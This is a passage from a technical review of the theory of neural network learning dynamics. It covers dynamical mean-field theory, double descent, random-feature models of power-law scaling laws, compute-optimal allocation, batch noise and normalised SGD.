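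Altieri, Biroli and Cammarota (2020), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory and Aging Dynamics*, extended the method to models in which C and R do not obey closed equations. They split the noise on the typical variable into a fast part and a slow part, which can be treated separately because the slow part hardly changes while the fast motion equilibrates. To fix the effective temperature, they required the fast motion to be marginal, meaning that C approaches its plateau as a power law in the lag rather than exponentially. They also treated systems with infinitely many slow timescales, such as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, in which variables interact in pairs. These systems also age, but their energy reaches its equilibrium value.

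The ageing form assumes that the system eventually moves arbitrarily far from any state it has visited, and this assumption can fail. According to *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024), researchers have seen strong ergodicity breaking, in which the system stays correlated with its past, in models that mix interactions of several orders p. Sellke cites simulations of such models in which the final energy depended on the starting temperature.

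### Does regression break ergodicity?

Li and Goldenfeld apply these ideas to double descent, in which test loss rises to a peak and then falls as a model gains parameters. They argue that the peak is a phase transition. In their account, a model with more parameters than samples violates the fluctuation-dissipation relation and keeps a permanent memory of its starting weights, and this is why it generalises.

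Their model is the least-squares regression described above, with batches chosen at random. With the learning rate taken to zero and no penalty on large weights, the batches only change the speed of training. Their measure of broken ergodicity is the constant 1 − P/N, which Bordelon and Pehlevan had already identified as the fraction of zero eigenvalues. The permanent memory is therefore real, but it does not require a large system, since a student with three weights and two samples also has it. There is also no ageing, because the response still depends only on the lag.

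The violation of the fluctuation-dissipation relation is less convincing. For P > N, the authors derive a relation between the imaginary part of R(ω) and the transform of the correlation, after removing the constant due to label noise. Apart from a constant factor, both sides equal

∫ ρ(λ)/(λ² + ω²) dλ.

This identity holds for any symmetric matrix, so at every nonzero frequency it holds for P < N as well. The two cases differ only at ω = 0, because of the zero eigenvalues. The derivation also assumes that the correlation depends only on the lag at late times. Without label noise, the correlation is C(0,0) R_h(t + t'), which depends on the sum of the two times. When P > N, the weights then come to rest, and there are no lasting fluctuations for an equilibrium relation to describe.

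Their formula for the final test loss also makes it hard to attribute good generalisation to memory. For P < N, it is the formula from the previous section with the first term, 1 − P/N, multiplied by C(0,0) to allow for any starting weights. This term is the memory, and it adds to the loss. Random starting weights increase C(0,0) and so raise the loss. The loss falls just beyond the peak because the other term, the fitted noise, shrinks faster than the memory term grows. With C(0,0) = σ² = 1, the final loss is 2.5 for a student with twice as many weights as samples and 2.01 for one with ten times as many, compared with 2 for an untrained student.

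Li and Goldenfeld's description of the peak is better supported. Near P = N, they multiplied the loss by |1 − N/P| and the time by (1 − N/P)², and the curves for different ratios fell on a single calculated function. Simulations with 10,000 samples agreed with it. They think the same scaling probably holds for other architectures, but they leave that to future work.

### Fast and slow variables

Singular perturbation theory is useful when some parts of a system move much faster than others. One first writes t = T(m)·s, where T(m) is a timescale that depends on the width m, and s is time measured in units of T(m). One then solves the equations for large m at fixed s, once for each timescale, and joins the solutions.

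For example, let u be fast and v slow:

du/dt = m(v − u), dv/dt = −u, with u(0) = 0 and v(0) = 1.

On the fast scale, T(m) = 1/m, and the equations become du/ds = v − u and dv/ds = −u/m. For large m, v stays at its initial value of 1, so u = 1 − e^(−s). On the slow scale, T(m) = 1, and the first equation becomes (1/m) du/ds = v − u. The left-hand side is negligible for large m, so u = v. Substituting this into the second equation eliminates the fast variable u and gives dv/ds = −v, so v = A e^(−s) for some constant A.

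The slow equations cannot fix A, because they do not apply at the start. Matching does. At an intermediate time such as t = 1/√m, the fast clock reads √m, which is very late, and the slow clock reads 1/√m, which is very early. The fast solution there gives u = 1 and the slow one gives u = A, so A = 1. Adding the two solutions and subtracting the value they share gives u ≈ e^(−t) − e^(−mt). For m = 100:

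| t | Fast solution for u | Slow solution for u | Combined | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.622 | 0.631 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.372 |

In a real problem the timescales are not known in advance. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, find them by requiring the important terms to be of equal size. In their network, the second-layer weights learn faster than the first-layer weights by a factor 1/ε. At one early stage, the equations reduce in essence to

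ε du/dt = cv, dv/dt = cu,

where u is a neuron's second-layer weight relative to the average, v is the neuron's alignment with the direction it has to learn, also relative to the average, and c is a constant. Suppose that t is of order ε^γ and v of order ε^δ, while u is of order one. The first equation balances if 1 − γ = δ, and the second if δ = γ, so both exponents are ½. The solution grows exponentially in t/√ε. After a time of order √ε log(1/ε), u is no longer of order one and the next stage needs a new scale. With ε = 10^(−6) and c = 1, that happens at about t = 0.0035. The authors call the method classical but non-rigorous, and proved the resulting picture only in special cases.

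DMFT requires rescaling both arguments of C and R and splitting the memory integrals between the recent and the distant past. In the slow stage of the ageing solution, for example, the derivative ∂C/∂t is negligible, like the left-hand side dropped above. Neglecting it again loses information, because the slow equations allow any exponent ν. Cugliandolo and Kurchan note that finding ν takes careful matching with the other stages. The same approach, with width setting the timescale, describes the slow weight growth that delays overfitting.

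### The order of limits

The DMFT equations hold in the limit of infinite system size at a fixed time, and late-time formulas then take time to infinity. A real network has a fixed size and trains for a long time, so its behaviour may differ from these formulas if the two limits do not commute.

The toy system above shows the difficulty. At any fixed t, the approximation v ≈ e^(−t) becomes exact as m grows. But the true decay rate is about 1 + 1/m, so the relative error grows with t. By t = m the approximation is too large by a factor of about 2.7, however large m is.

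With random matrices, the problem comes from the smallest eigenvalues. The τ^(−3/2) law above requires a continuous density of eigenvalues down to zero, but a matrix with N rows has only N eigenvalues. On average, fewer than one of them is below (4.7/N)^(2/3), so the power law ends at a time of about the reciprocal of this value, which is of order N^(2/3) and is roughly 36 for N = 1,000 and 3,600 for N = 1,000,000. Afterwards the response decays or grows exponentially, depending on whether the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is positive or negative. *Large time zero temperature dynamics of the spherical p=2-spin glass model* (2015) examines the same problem in a spin glass with pairwise couplings. Earlier work took N to infinity first, so the semicircle law applied. At finite N the calculation needs the density of eigenvalues close to the smallest one, for which there was no exact formula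 in the case that matters most for the model.

How long the infinite-size equations remain accurate depends on the problem. In regression with P = N, the smallest eigenvalue is of order 1/N², so the √t growth of the test loss can continue until t is of order N², or several hundred thousand for N = 1,000. If P/N is fixed at a value other than 1, the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero, and the final loss is the same whether N or t is taken to infinity first. In the p-spin model, energy barriers proportional to N separate the minima below the threshold, so a finite system needs a time exponential in N to reach equilibrium. Equilibrium theory is therefore correct in principle for any finite N, but DMFT describes the behaviour on observable timescales.

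For networks that learn features, long-time behaviour usually can't be read from a spectrum. Berthier and colleagues take width and input dimension to infinity, then ε to zero. Their bound on the error of the reduced equations grows exponentially with training time and with 1/ε², so it guarantees very little when ε is small. In their simulations, the reduced equations were far more accurate than the bound suggests. With ε = 0.001 and only 50 neurons, they closely matched the real network's loss throughout training.

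## From many learning rates to power-law loss curves

In lazy training, the error on each component of the target shrinks exponentially, yet measured losses fall as power laws. Both can hold if there are very many components and their learning rates cover a wide enough range. Bordelon and colleagues showed this in what they considered the simplest model where training time, model size and the amount of data can each limit how far the loss falls. The model reproduces the standard formula for L(t,N), and two properties of the kernel and the target determine the exponents r_t and r_N.

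### A student with random features

The target is a sum of uncorrelated features ψ_k(x), where ψ_k has variance λ_k:

y(x) = Σ_k w*_k ψ_k(x).

The ψ_k stand for the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network's NTK, and there may be infinitely many of them. The student has no direct access to them. It has N features of its own, each a random mixture of all the ψ_k, and it trains one weight per mixture:

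f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i w_i Σ_k A_ik ψ_k(x).

The entries A_ik are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. They stay fixed during training, which makes the model lazy.

The mixing represents finite width, because a finite network's kernel features are also combinations of the infinite-width ones. In a real network the mixing matrix is generally unknown. Bordelon and colleagues chose a random A because it keeps the mathematics tractable and makes the student's kernel approach the infinite-width kernel as N grows.

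Let h_k be the difference between w*_k and the student's effective weight on ψ_k, which is (1/√N) Σ_i A_ik w_i. Under gradient flow on P samples with noiseless labels,

dh/dt = −(AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/P) h, L_test(t) = Σ_k λ_k h_k(t)²,

where each row of Ψ holds the features of one sample. Least-squares regression had only the second of these two random matrices. The first has rank at most N and the second has rank at most P, so h can change in at most min(N,P) directions. If the target has infinitely many components, some error always remains.

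A product of two symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that the test loss of this model can therefore rise during training even without label noise. For the same reason, the eigenvalues alone do not determine the loss curve.

### The transfer function

To derive the DMFT equations, Bordelon and colleagues split the product into four multiplications, so that each step is linear in one random matrix. They then applied the cavity argument three times, adding one target feature, one sample and one student feature. The central result is a transfer function for each mode,

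H_k(t) = ∂⟨h_k(t)⟩/∂w*_k,

which is the average fraction of w*_k that the student has still to learn at time t. It starts at 1. In frequency space,

H_k(ω) = 1/(iω + λ_k R_1(ω) R_3(ω)),

R_1(ω) = 1 − n(ω)/P, R_3(ω) = 1 − n(ω)/N,

n(ω) = Σ_k λ_k R_1 R_3/(iω + λ_k R_1 R_3).

The term iω comes from the time derivative, and λ_k is the rate at which an infinitely wide network with unlimited data would learn mode k. R_1, called R_Δ in the regression problem, is the response of a sample's error to a perturbation. R_3 is the corresponding response for one of the student's N features. If N and P are infinite, R_1 and R_3 equal 1 and H_k(t) = e^(−λ_k t).

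The sum n(ω) is easiest to interpret with 1/t in place of iω. The term for mode k is then close to 1 if the student has had time to learn that mode, and close to 0 otherwise. So n is roughly the number of modes learned by time t, with partly learned modes counted as fractions. R_3 is the share of the student's features that these modes have not yet used up, and R_1 is the same share for the samples. As these shares shrink, the student learns every remaining mode more slowly, and learning stops when n reaches the smaller of N and P. This is why larger models train faster in this theory, even at times when the smaller models are still far from their limits.

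Finite N and P also spread the single rate λ_k into a range of rates, so H_k(t) is a mixture of exponentials. The part of the mixture with rate zero is the fraction of mode k that the student never learns.

The test loss has two parts:

L_test(t) = Σ_k λ_k (w*_k)² H_k(t)² + variance.

The sum is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging the outputs of infinitely many students, each with different random features and a different sample. The variance comes from the randomness in drawing a single A and a single data set.

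### The time law

These equations hold for any eigenvalues and any target. To get scaling laws, Bordelon and colleagues assumed that both are power laws:

λ_k ~ k^(−b), λ_k (w*_k)² ~ k^(−bβ−1).

Under the second assumption, the target's variance beyond mode k falls as k^(−bβ), which defines the source exponent β. The spectral exponent b must exceed 1, because otherwise the total variance of infinitely many features would be infinite.

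With N and P infinite, the loss is

L(t) = Σ_k k^(−bβ−1) e^(−2t k^(−b)).

Mode k takes a time of about k^b to learn. By time t the student has therefore learned about the first t^(1/b) modes, and the variance of the rest is (t^(1/b))^(−bβ) = t^(−β). Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting u = 2t k^(−b) gives the constant as well:

L(t) ≈ (Γ(β)/b) (2t)^(−β),

where Γ is the gamma function.

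Each term in the sum is an exponential, but the curve never looks exponential because there is always another mode that is a little slower and contributes a little less. For b = 1.25, the tenth mode takes about 18 times as long as the first, the hundredth 316 times as long, and the thousandth 5,600 times as long.

A different spectrum gives a different loss curve. Bordelon and Pehlevan consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a kernel that depends only on the scalar product of two inputs. About d^k eigenfunctions are then polynomials of degree k, and they share an eigenvalue of about d^(−k). The student learns the linear part of the target in a time of order d, the quadratic part in a time of order d², and so on. For large d, the loss therefore falls in steps with long flat stretches between them, so the power law in time depends on the smoothness of the spectrum.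 The theory derives that power law from power laws in the eigenvalues and the target, but it does not explain why the eigenvalues and the target should follow them.

### The size and data laws

The final loss follows from the low-frequency limit. Suppose first that the data are unlimited, so that R_1 = 1. Learning stops when n = N, which means that R_3 goes to zero as ω does. Writing R_3 ≈ iωr for small ω gives

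N = Σ_k λ_k r/(1 + λ_k r), H_k(∞) = 1/(1 + λ_k r).

With λ_k = k^(−b), the sum grows as r^(1/b), so r is proportional to N^b. Apart from a constant, the fraction of mode k that the student never learns is 1/(1 + (N/k)^b). This is close to 0 for k well below N and close to 1 for k well above N. In effect, a student with N features stops improving at the point an infinitely wide student reaches after a time of order N^b.

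The constant can matter in practice. For b = 1.25, the mode that the student ends up half-learning is about number N/4.3, rather than N, because many weaker modes, each learned only slightly, take up the rest of the capacity.

The bias now has two contributions. Modes beyond N contribute their whole variance, which is N^(−bβ). Each mode below N keeps a fraction (k/N)^b of its original error, and squaring this and summing over the modes gives

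N^(−2b) Σ_(k<N) k^(2b−bβ−1).

If β is below 2, the sum grows as N^(2b−bβ), so this contribution also scales as N^(−bβ). If β is above 2, the sum converges and the first few modes dominate, so the contribution scales as N^(−2b). The bias therefore falls as N^(−b·min(β,2)).

The equations for R_1 and R_3 are symmetric in N and P, so the same argument with unlimited features and P samples gives a bias of P^(−b·min(β,2)). In that case the variance only multiplies the bias by a constant, so the exponent applies to the whole loss.

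Bordelon and colleagues state the same exponent for model size, but their derivation leaves out the variance. When one also solves for the correlation functions, the final loss for unlimited data is

L(N) = Σ_k λ_k (w*_k)²/(1 + λ_k r),

with one factor of 1 + λ_k r where the bias has two. This loss falls with exponent b·min(β,1). The difference arises because random mixtures cannot reproduce even the strongest modes exactly, and what they miss varies from one draw of A to the next. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, found the same limit by a different method.

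The two versions agree for hard tasks, those with β below 1. For these tasks Σ_k (w*_k)² is infinite, so even an infinitely wide lazy network would need weights of unbounded total size to represent the target. According to Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, hard tasks are more representative of real data than the easier ones that much of kernel theory assumes. For a hard task, the three limits combine into

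L(t,N,P) ≈ c_t t^(−β) + c_N N^(−bβ) + c_P P^(−bβ).

This is the standard formula with a term added for limited data. All three terms arise because the student learns the modes up to some cut-off and misses the rest. The cut-off is proportional to N, P or t^(1/b), depending on the term. Size and data share an exponent because each additional feature or sample lets the student learn roughly one more mode. Time has a smaller exponent because each mode takes longer to learn than the one before.

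So r_t = β, r_N = bβ, and their ratio is b. This ratio is a more specific prediction than the existence of power laws, because b can be measured separately, using the kernel at the start of training.

Simulations with b = 1.25 and β = 0.4 confirmed the difference between the exponents. Bordelon and colleagues also fixed the number of samples at 128 and increased N. Larger students converged faster, but each increase in N improved the final loss by less, because the amount of data had become the limit.

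### Why width matters differently early and late

The model produces two apparently conflicting results that earlier work had found for finite-width networks. Early in training, the gap between a network's loss curve and the infinite-width curve shrinks as 1/width, whatever the task. After long training, the gap shrinks as a different power of width, which depends on the task and the architecture.

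Early behaviour corresponds to high frequencies, where n is small and R_3 ≈ 1 − c/(iωN), with c = Σ_k λ_k. Substituting this into the transfer function, again with unlimited data, gives

H_k(t) ≈ e^(−λ_k t) + (c/(Nλ_k)) [1 − (1 + λ_k t) e^(−λ_k t)].

The correction is proportional to 1/N for every spectrum and every target, because the student's kernel is an average over N random features and its squared deviation from the infinite-width kernel is therefore of order 1/N. The bracket is close to (λ_k t)²/2 at first, so the correction starts at zero and grows during training.

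An expansion in 1/N works only while the student has learned far fewer than N modes, at times well below N^b. After that, the student has used all its features, and its distance from the infinite-width curve is the size limit N^(−bβ). For b = 1.25 and β = 0.4, doubling the width halves the gap early in training but reduces it only by a factor of 1.4 at the end. In the simulations, the gap fell as 1/N at early times, and the final loss fell as N^(−1/2). Varying P instead of N gave the same two powers.

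Estimating a size exponent from runs that are too short may therefore give a value near 1 regardless of the task. With 1,000 features and b = 1.25, the change occurs after on the order of 5,600 times the learning time of the first mode.

### Dividing a compute budget

Suppose data are plentiful, as with a very large data set or a single pass through fresh examples with little batch noise. Then only training time and model size limit the loss.

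For a hard task, the general rule for dividing a compute budget then applies with r_t = β and r_N = bβ, which gives

N ~ F^(1/(1+b)), t ~ F^(b/(1+b)), L ~ F^(−bβ/(1+b)).

(The appendix where Bordelon and colleagues derive the rule mistakenly gives t the same exponent as N, but the main text has the correct one.) The best t is of order N^b, so training should stop at about the time the student runs out of features. A shorter run would leave features unused, and a longer one would use computation on a model that can hardly improve. The division of computation between N and t depends only on b, but how much the loss falls with extra computation also depends on β.

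For b = 1.25 and β = 0.4, the exponents are:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against time | β | 0.40 |
| Loss against model size | bβ | 0.50 |
| Loss against computation | bβ/(1+b) | 0.22 |
| Best training time against computation | b/(1+b) | 0.56 |
| Best model size against computation | 1/(1+b) | 0.44 |

With ten times the computation, one should therefore train a model 2.8 times as large for 3.6 times as long, which lowers the reducible loss by 40%. Halving it takes about 23 times the computation.

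Bordelon and colleagues tested the rule on students with between 32 and 1,024 features. For each amount of compute, they took the lowest loss any student reached, and these minima fell with the predicted slope. They also varied b while holding the target's variance in each mode fixed. The size exponent of the final losses stayed the same, but the compute exponent changed with b, as the theory predicts.

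Because b exceeds 1, the rule always makes training time grow faster than model size. Bordelon and colleagues consider this consistent with the slight asymmetry in Hoffmann's results for language models and with the larger asymmetry other researchers found for simple networks trained on images. Hoffmann's nearly equal exponents would require b to be close to 1. For any b above 1, the model's exponent for N is below one half, which does not fit Kaplan's recommendation that N should grow as F^0.73.

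These comparisons depend on what N stands for. In the random-feature model, N is both the number of trained weights and the quantity that controls finite-width noise. In a deep network, the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so the compute exponents differ depending on whether N is the number of weights or the width.

### Why a larger model beats an ensemble

Instead of enlarging a model, one could train several small ones from different random starts and average their outputs. Experiments had shown that even a large ensemble of small models does not match an infinitely wide one, so finite width does more than add noise to the infinite-width solution. The transfer function explains why. Averaging removes the part of the variance that comes from A but not the bias, which depends on H_k, and H_k is the same for every student of size N.

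Take E students with N features each, trained for a time t on unlimited data, at a cost of F = NEt. Their averaged output has the loss

L = bias(N,t) + V(N,t)/(NE),

where V/N is the variance of a single student. Now replace them with one student that has NE features. The cost is the same and so is the denominator in the second term. If the bias and V both decrease as the number of features grows, the single large student always has the lower loss.

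For power-law features with β below 1 and large N, the formulas for the final loss imply that the bias is a fraction 1 − β of a single student's loss. With β = 0.4, averaging two students removes 20% of the loss, and averaging infinitely many removes 40%. If b = 1.25, doubling the size of one student removes 29%, and a student 2.8 times as large matches the infinite ensemble. Ensembling improves only the constant in front of the power law. In the simulations of Bordelon and colleagues, a larger model also reached a lower loss than an ensemble for the same amount of computation.

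The argument can fail when data are scarce, because V may then increase with N. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the case of a target with finitely many components of equal variance. With half as many samples as components and 0.4 times as many features as components, the student has a final test loss of 3, compared with 1 for an untrained student. Almost all of this loss is variance, and averaging over many students with separate features and separate data sets reduces it to 0.36. Adding a few features to the single student increases its loss, which diverges when N equals P.

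### Easier tasks

The compute-optimal rule above assumes that the loss is a sum of one term in t and one in N. Paquette and colleagues showed that this is enough only for hard tasks. They studied the same random-feature model trained by SGD with a new batch at every step and a fixed learning rate. The expected loss after s steps obeys

L(s) = G(s) + Σ_(s'<s) K(s − 1 − s') L(s').

G is the loss under gradient descent without batch noise. The sum adds the noise from every earlier step, which is proportional to the loss at that step, and K describes how the effect of one step's noise fades.

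They computed G and K with random matrix theory instead of DMFT, replacing the random matrix with a deterministic approximation that contains an unknown function m(z). The central equation, the one for m(z), is the same as the DMFT equation for R_3 with unlimited data and z = −iω. Their proofs apply to this approximation, which agreed with the simulations, but they did not prove that it matches the random model closely enough.

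In the notation used here, for b above 1 and without constants, their result is

L(t,N) ≈ t^(−β) + N^(−b·min(β,1)) + (1/N) t^(−(1−1/b)) + (η/B) t^(−(2−1/b)),

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The third term is a finite-width transient. Random mixing scatters a small part of the strongest modes over many slow directions, and the student needs a long time to recover it. The fourth term comes from batch noise. The exponents of both depend on the spectrum but not on the target. If β is below 1, the loss from unlearned modes is so large that it hides them. On easier tasks that loss falls faster, and they determine the optimum:

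| Task | Terms that balance at the optimum | Best N | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: β < 1 | time limit and size limit | F^(1/(1+b)) | F^(−bβ/(1+b)) |
| Easy: 1 < β < 2 − 1/b | time limit and finite-width transient | F^((1+bβ−b)/(1+bβ)) | F^(−bβ/(1+bβ)) |
| Very easy: β > 2 − 1/b | batch noise and finite-width transient | F^(1/2) | F^(−(1−1/(2b))) |

For example, with b = 2 and β = 1.4, the hard-task formula would predict that the loss falls as F^(−0.93), whereas the correct exponent is −0.74. On easy and very easy tasks, it is best to stop training as soon as the transient becomes the largest term, well before the model reaches the limit set by its size. Waiting for the transient to decay is never worthwhile, because training a larger model with the same computation gives a lower loss.

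These are three of the paper's seven cases. The other four have b below 1, which requires the number of target features to stay proportional to N and the learning rate to shrink as that number grows.

The best N grows as F^(1/2) over much of the range of exponents, including the very easy tasks and two of the four cases with b below 1. Paquette and colleagues take this as a sign of a universal law and as theoretical support for Hoffmann's rule that size and data should grow together. The support is weaker than it looks, because if real tasks are hard and b is above 1, the best N always grows more slowly than F^(1/2), and the split between size and data becomes equal only as b approaches 1.

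Their simulations used between 200 and 12,800 features. At the boundary between easy and very easy tasks, the measured compute exponent was 0.648 and the predicted one was 0.643. Two of Hoffmann's methods for estimating the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, where theory predicts 0.5. Agreement was worse near some boundaries between cases, where the fitted exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could simulate in one day on an A100 GPU. A straight line on a logarithmic plot may therefore give an exponent that would change if the experiment continued, even in a model that obeys exact power laws in the limit.

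### Work on the model since 2024

Theorists now use the random-feature model as a standard test case, and recent papers mostly change the training algorithm. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the learning rate schedule as an optimal control problem. It also simplifies the student by giving it the N strongest target features instead of N random mixtures. This simplification keeps the size limit N^(−bβ) but removes the finite-width transient, because without mixing, no part of a strong mode ends up in a slow direction.

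*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses the original model to study momentum, in which each step also depends on earlier gradients. The theory uses the exponent of the data's spectrum to predict the best momentum schedule for training, and the prediction held in simulations of the model. In transformers, the exponents of the activation spectra were consistent with the schedules that worked best. This suggests that the spectrum is informative about real networks too, though it does not test the loss exponents.

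*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) studies signSGD, which replaces each gradient with its sign so that every weight moves by the same amount in each step. It derives the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and learning rate, and finds that taking signs changes the effect of batch noise enough to alter the scaling law. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm assumed that no eigenvalue falls below some fixed positive value. In that case there is a slowest mode, and the loss approaches its limit exponentially. The loss follows a power law only when the eigenvalues continue towards zero.

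## Reused data, batch noise and step-size rules

The scaling laws in the previous section mostly assume plentiful data and very small steps. Real training runs may reuse examples many times, estimate each gradient from a small batch and take large steps. All three affect the late part of the loss curve, and the random-feature model is simple enough to show how.

### How the train-test gap builds up

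In least-squares regression, the error Δ on a training sample equals the error on a fresh sample minus a memory term. The random-feature model has an equation of the same form:

Δ(t) = u_Δ(t) + ε − (1/P) ∫_0^t R_h(t,t') Δ(t') dt'.

R_h is now a sum over the modes, weighted by λ_k. If a sample pushes on the weights at time t', R_h(t,t') measures how much of the resulting change in the student's output on that sample remains at time t. Bordelon and colleagues moved the memory term to the other side and averaged the square, which gives the gap exactly for large N and P:

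L_test(t) − L_train(t) = (2/P) ∫_0^t R_h(t,t') C_Δ(t,t') dt' + (1/P²) ∫_0^t ∫_0^t R_h(t,t') R_h(t,s') C_Δ(t',s') dt' ds'.

(They define the response with the opposite sign, so their first term has a minus.)

At first R_h equals c = Σ_k λ_k, so the gap starts at zero and grows as 2ct L_test(0)/P. Later, for a wide student and a large data set, R_h(t,t') is close to Σ_k λ_k e^(−λ_k(t−t')). Its integral over the past is

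n(t) = Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t)),

the number of modes learned so far. The gap is then roughly 2n(t)/P times the loss, so it depends on how many modes the student has learned per training sample.

This explains why larger data sets overfit later. With power-law eigenvalues, n grows as t^(1/b), and the gap becomes comparable to the loss after a time of order P^b. For b = 1.25, β = 0.4 and noiseless labels, the gap reaches a tenth of the loss at about t = 17 with 1,000 samples and about t = 300 with 10,000.

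If N is below P, the final train loss is (1 − N/P)² times the final test loss for any spectrum, as in least-squares regression. If N is above P, the train loss eventually decays exponentially to zero, while the test loss levels off.

### Why test loss can rise without label noise

The gap can grow without the test loss rising. In regression with equal-variance inputs and noiseless labels, the test loss never rises, because M is symmetric. In the random-feature model, M is the product (AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/P), which is usually not symmetric. Its eigenvalues are still real and non-negative, so the error along each eigenvector shrinks or stays constant. But the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, so two large errors along nearly parallel eigenvectors can almost cancel at the start. If one then decays faster than the other, the total error grows.

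A student with one weight and one training sample is enough to show this. Let the target be y = x_2 and the student be f = w x_1, where x_1 and x_2 are independent with unit variance. The training sample is x = (0.5, 1), with target y = 1. Gradient flow gives w = 2(1 − e^(−t/4)), so the test loss, 1 + w², rises from 1 toward 5. The matrix M has eigenvalues 0.25 and 0, and a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues could not have raised the test loss.

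In large systems the effect is strongest when N = P. The response functions R_1 and R_3 are then equal, and both vanish as √(iω) at low frequency. Solving for the correlation function at low frequency gives a test loss that grows as t^(1/2). Suppose all target features have equal variance, and the student has half as many features and half as many samples as the target has features. If the untrained loss is 1, then at late times

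L_test ≈ 0.5 + 0.33 √t for the product matrix,

L_test ≈ 0.5 + 0.20/√t for a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues.

At t = 10,000 the losses are about 34 and 0.50. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare such pairs for a wider class of random matrices and again find that the correlation functions differ even though the spectra are the same.

They present this as a different mechanism from the one in which small eigenvalues amplify label noise. For Gaussian features, however, the two are closely related, because the part of the target that the student cannot express is independent of the student's features and so affects training exactly as label noise would. That part is x_2 in the one-weight example. In the large example it has variance 0.5, and substituting σ² = 0.5 into the noisy-label result for regression, 0.66 σ²√t, gives the same 0.33 √t.

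For power-law features the growth is 0.66 L(N) √(t/r), where L(N) is the student's final loss with unlimited data and r is proportional to N^b. The growth therefore becomes noticeable only after a time of order N^b, when the student has used all its features.

Bordelon and colleagues trained students of different sizes on 0.8 samples per target feature, with no label noise. After long training, the test loss peaked near N = P. Stopping each student when its test loss was lowest avoided this peak, and larger students always did better.

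### Batch noise in a single pass

If every step uses B new samples, the DMFT equation for mode k becomes

h_k(t+1) = h_k(t) − η u_A,k(t) − η Σ_(s≤t) R_3(t,s) [λ_k h_k(s) + u_B,k(s)],

where t counts steps. The noise u_A comes from the random mixing matrix A and vanishes as N grows. The noise u_B comes from the batch. It is independent from one step to the next, and its variance is λ_k L(s)/B. The memory R_3 remains because A is the same at every step. The memory R_1, which came from reusing samples, is gone, and train and test loss are equal.

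For a very wide student, u_A disappears and R_3 reduces to an instantaneous response. The noise from one step then shrinks in mode k by a factor 1 − ηλ_k at each later step. After j more steps, it adds K(j) times the loss at the step where it arose:

K(j) = (η²/B) Σ_k λ_k² (1 − ηλ_k)^(2j).

This is the K in Paquette's equation for the expected loss. With power-law eigenvalues it falls as (η²/B)(ηj)^(−(2−1/b)). On tasks with β above 1, most of the noise enters early, when the loss is high, and leaves a remainder of

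(η/B) t^(−(2−1/b)),

with t now equal to η times the number of steps. This term matters at late times only if the loss without noise falls faster, which requires β above 2 − 1/b. The threshold is 1.2 for b = 1.25 and 1.5 for b = 2. In their paper on feature learning, Bordelon and colleagues call such tasks super-easy. On hard tasks batch noise multiplies the loss by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged.

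Unlike a small data set, a small batch does not by itself limit how low the loss can go, because the batch noise shrinks as the loss falls.

K also shows when training becomes unstable. Its sum over all later steps is

(1/B) Σ_k ηλ_k/(2 − ηλ_k).

If this reaches 1, each step adds enough noise to keep the loss from decaying. For small η, the limit is η ≈ 2B/Σ_k λ_k, so larger batches allow larger steps.

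### A learning rate that grows as the gradient shrinks

Many optimisers in practical use adjust the size of a step to the size of recent gradients. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, isolate this feature by applying normalised SGD to the random-feature model:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)/|g(t)|,

where g is the batch gradient. (In a model with d target features they also multiply η by √d.) Every step has the same length, so the rule amounts to SGD with an effective learning rate η_eff(t) = η/|g(t)|, which rises as the gradient shrinks.

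Because η_eff changes over time, the response functions no longer depend only on the lag. Lavie and colleagues therefore write the equations with matrices whose rows and columns are time steps. Let Θ(t,s) equal η_eff(s) for s < t and zero otherwise. After a small simplification, the response equations are

H_k = (1 + λ_k Θ R_3)^(−1), R_3 = 1 − (1/N) Σ_k (1 − H_k).

As before, H_k gives the fraction of mode k still to learn, and R_3 the share of unused features. The correlations C_k of the weight errors and G of the gradients obey

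C_k = H_k [w*_k² J + Θ(G/N + λ_k R_3 D R_3ᵀ)Θᵀ] H_kᵀ,

G = R_3 { Σ_k λ_k H_k [λ_k w*_k² J + D + λ_k Θ(G/N)Θᵀ] H_kᵀ } R_3ᵀ.

All entries of J are one, and D is diagonal with entries L(t)/B, where L(t) = Σ_k λ_k C_k(t,t). Since G(t,t) is the squared length of the gradient, η_eff(t) = η/√G(t,t) closes the system. The right-hand sides depend only on quantities already known at each step, so a program can solve the equations forward in time.

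For very small steps, normalisation changes only the speed of training. The weights follow the same path as under gradient flow, on a clock τ that advances at the rate 1/|g|. On that clock the loss falls as τ^(−β) and |g|² as τ^(−(β+1)). Real time t therefore obeys dt/dτ ~ τ^(−(β+1)/2), and integrating this gives three cases:

| Task | Loss under gradient flow | Loss under normalised flow |
|---|---|---|
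| β < 1 | t^(−β) | t^(−2β/(1−β)) |
| β = 1 | t^(−1) | exponential decay |
| β > 1 | t^(−β) | (T − t)^(2β/(β−1)), zero at a finite time T |

For β = 0.4, the exponent rises from 0.40 to 1.33. The exponents for model size and data stay the same because the path has not changed.

### Where the acceleration stops

With steps of finite size, η_eff cannot grow forever. Lavie and colleagues find three ways in which it levels off.

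With more student features than target features and a large batch, η_eff stops at 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the student's kernel. Above this value, each step overshoots so far in the steepest direction that the error there changes sign and grows. The gradient then grows too, which brings η_eff back down to the limit. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

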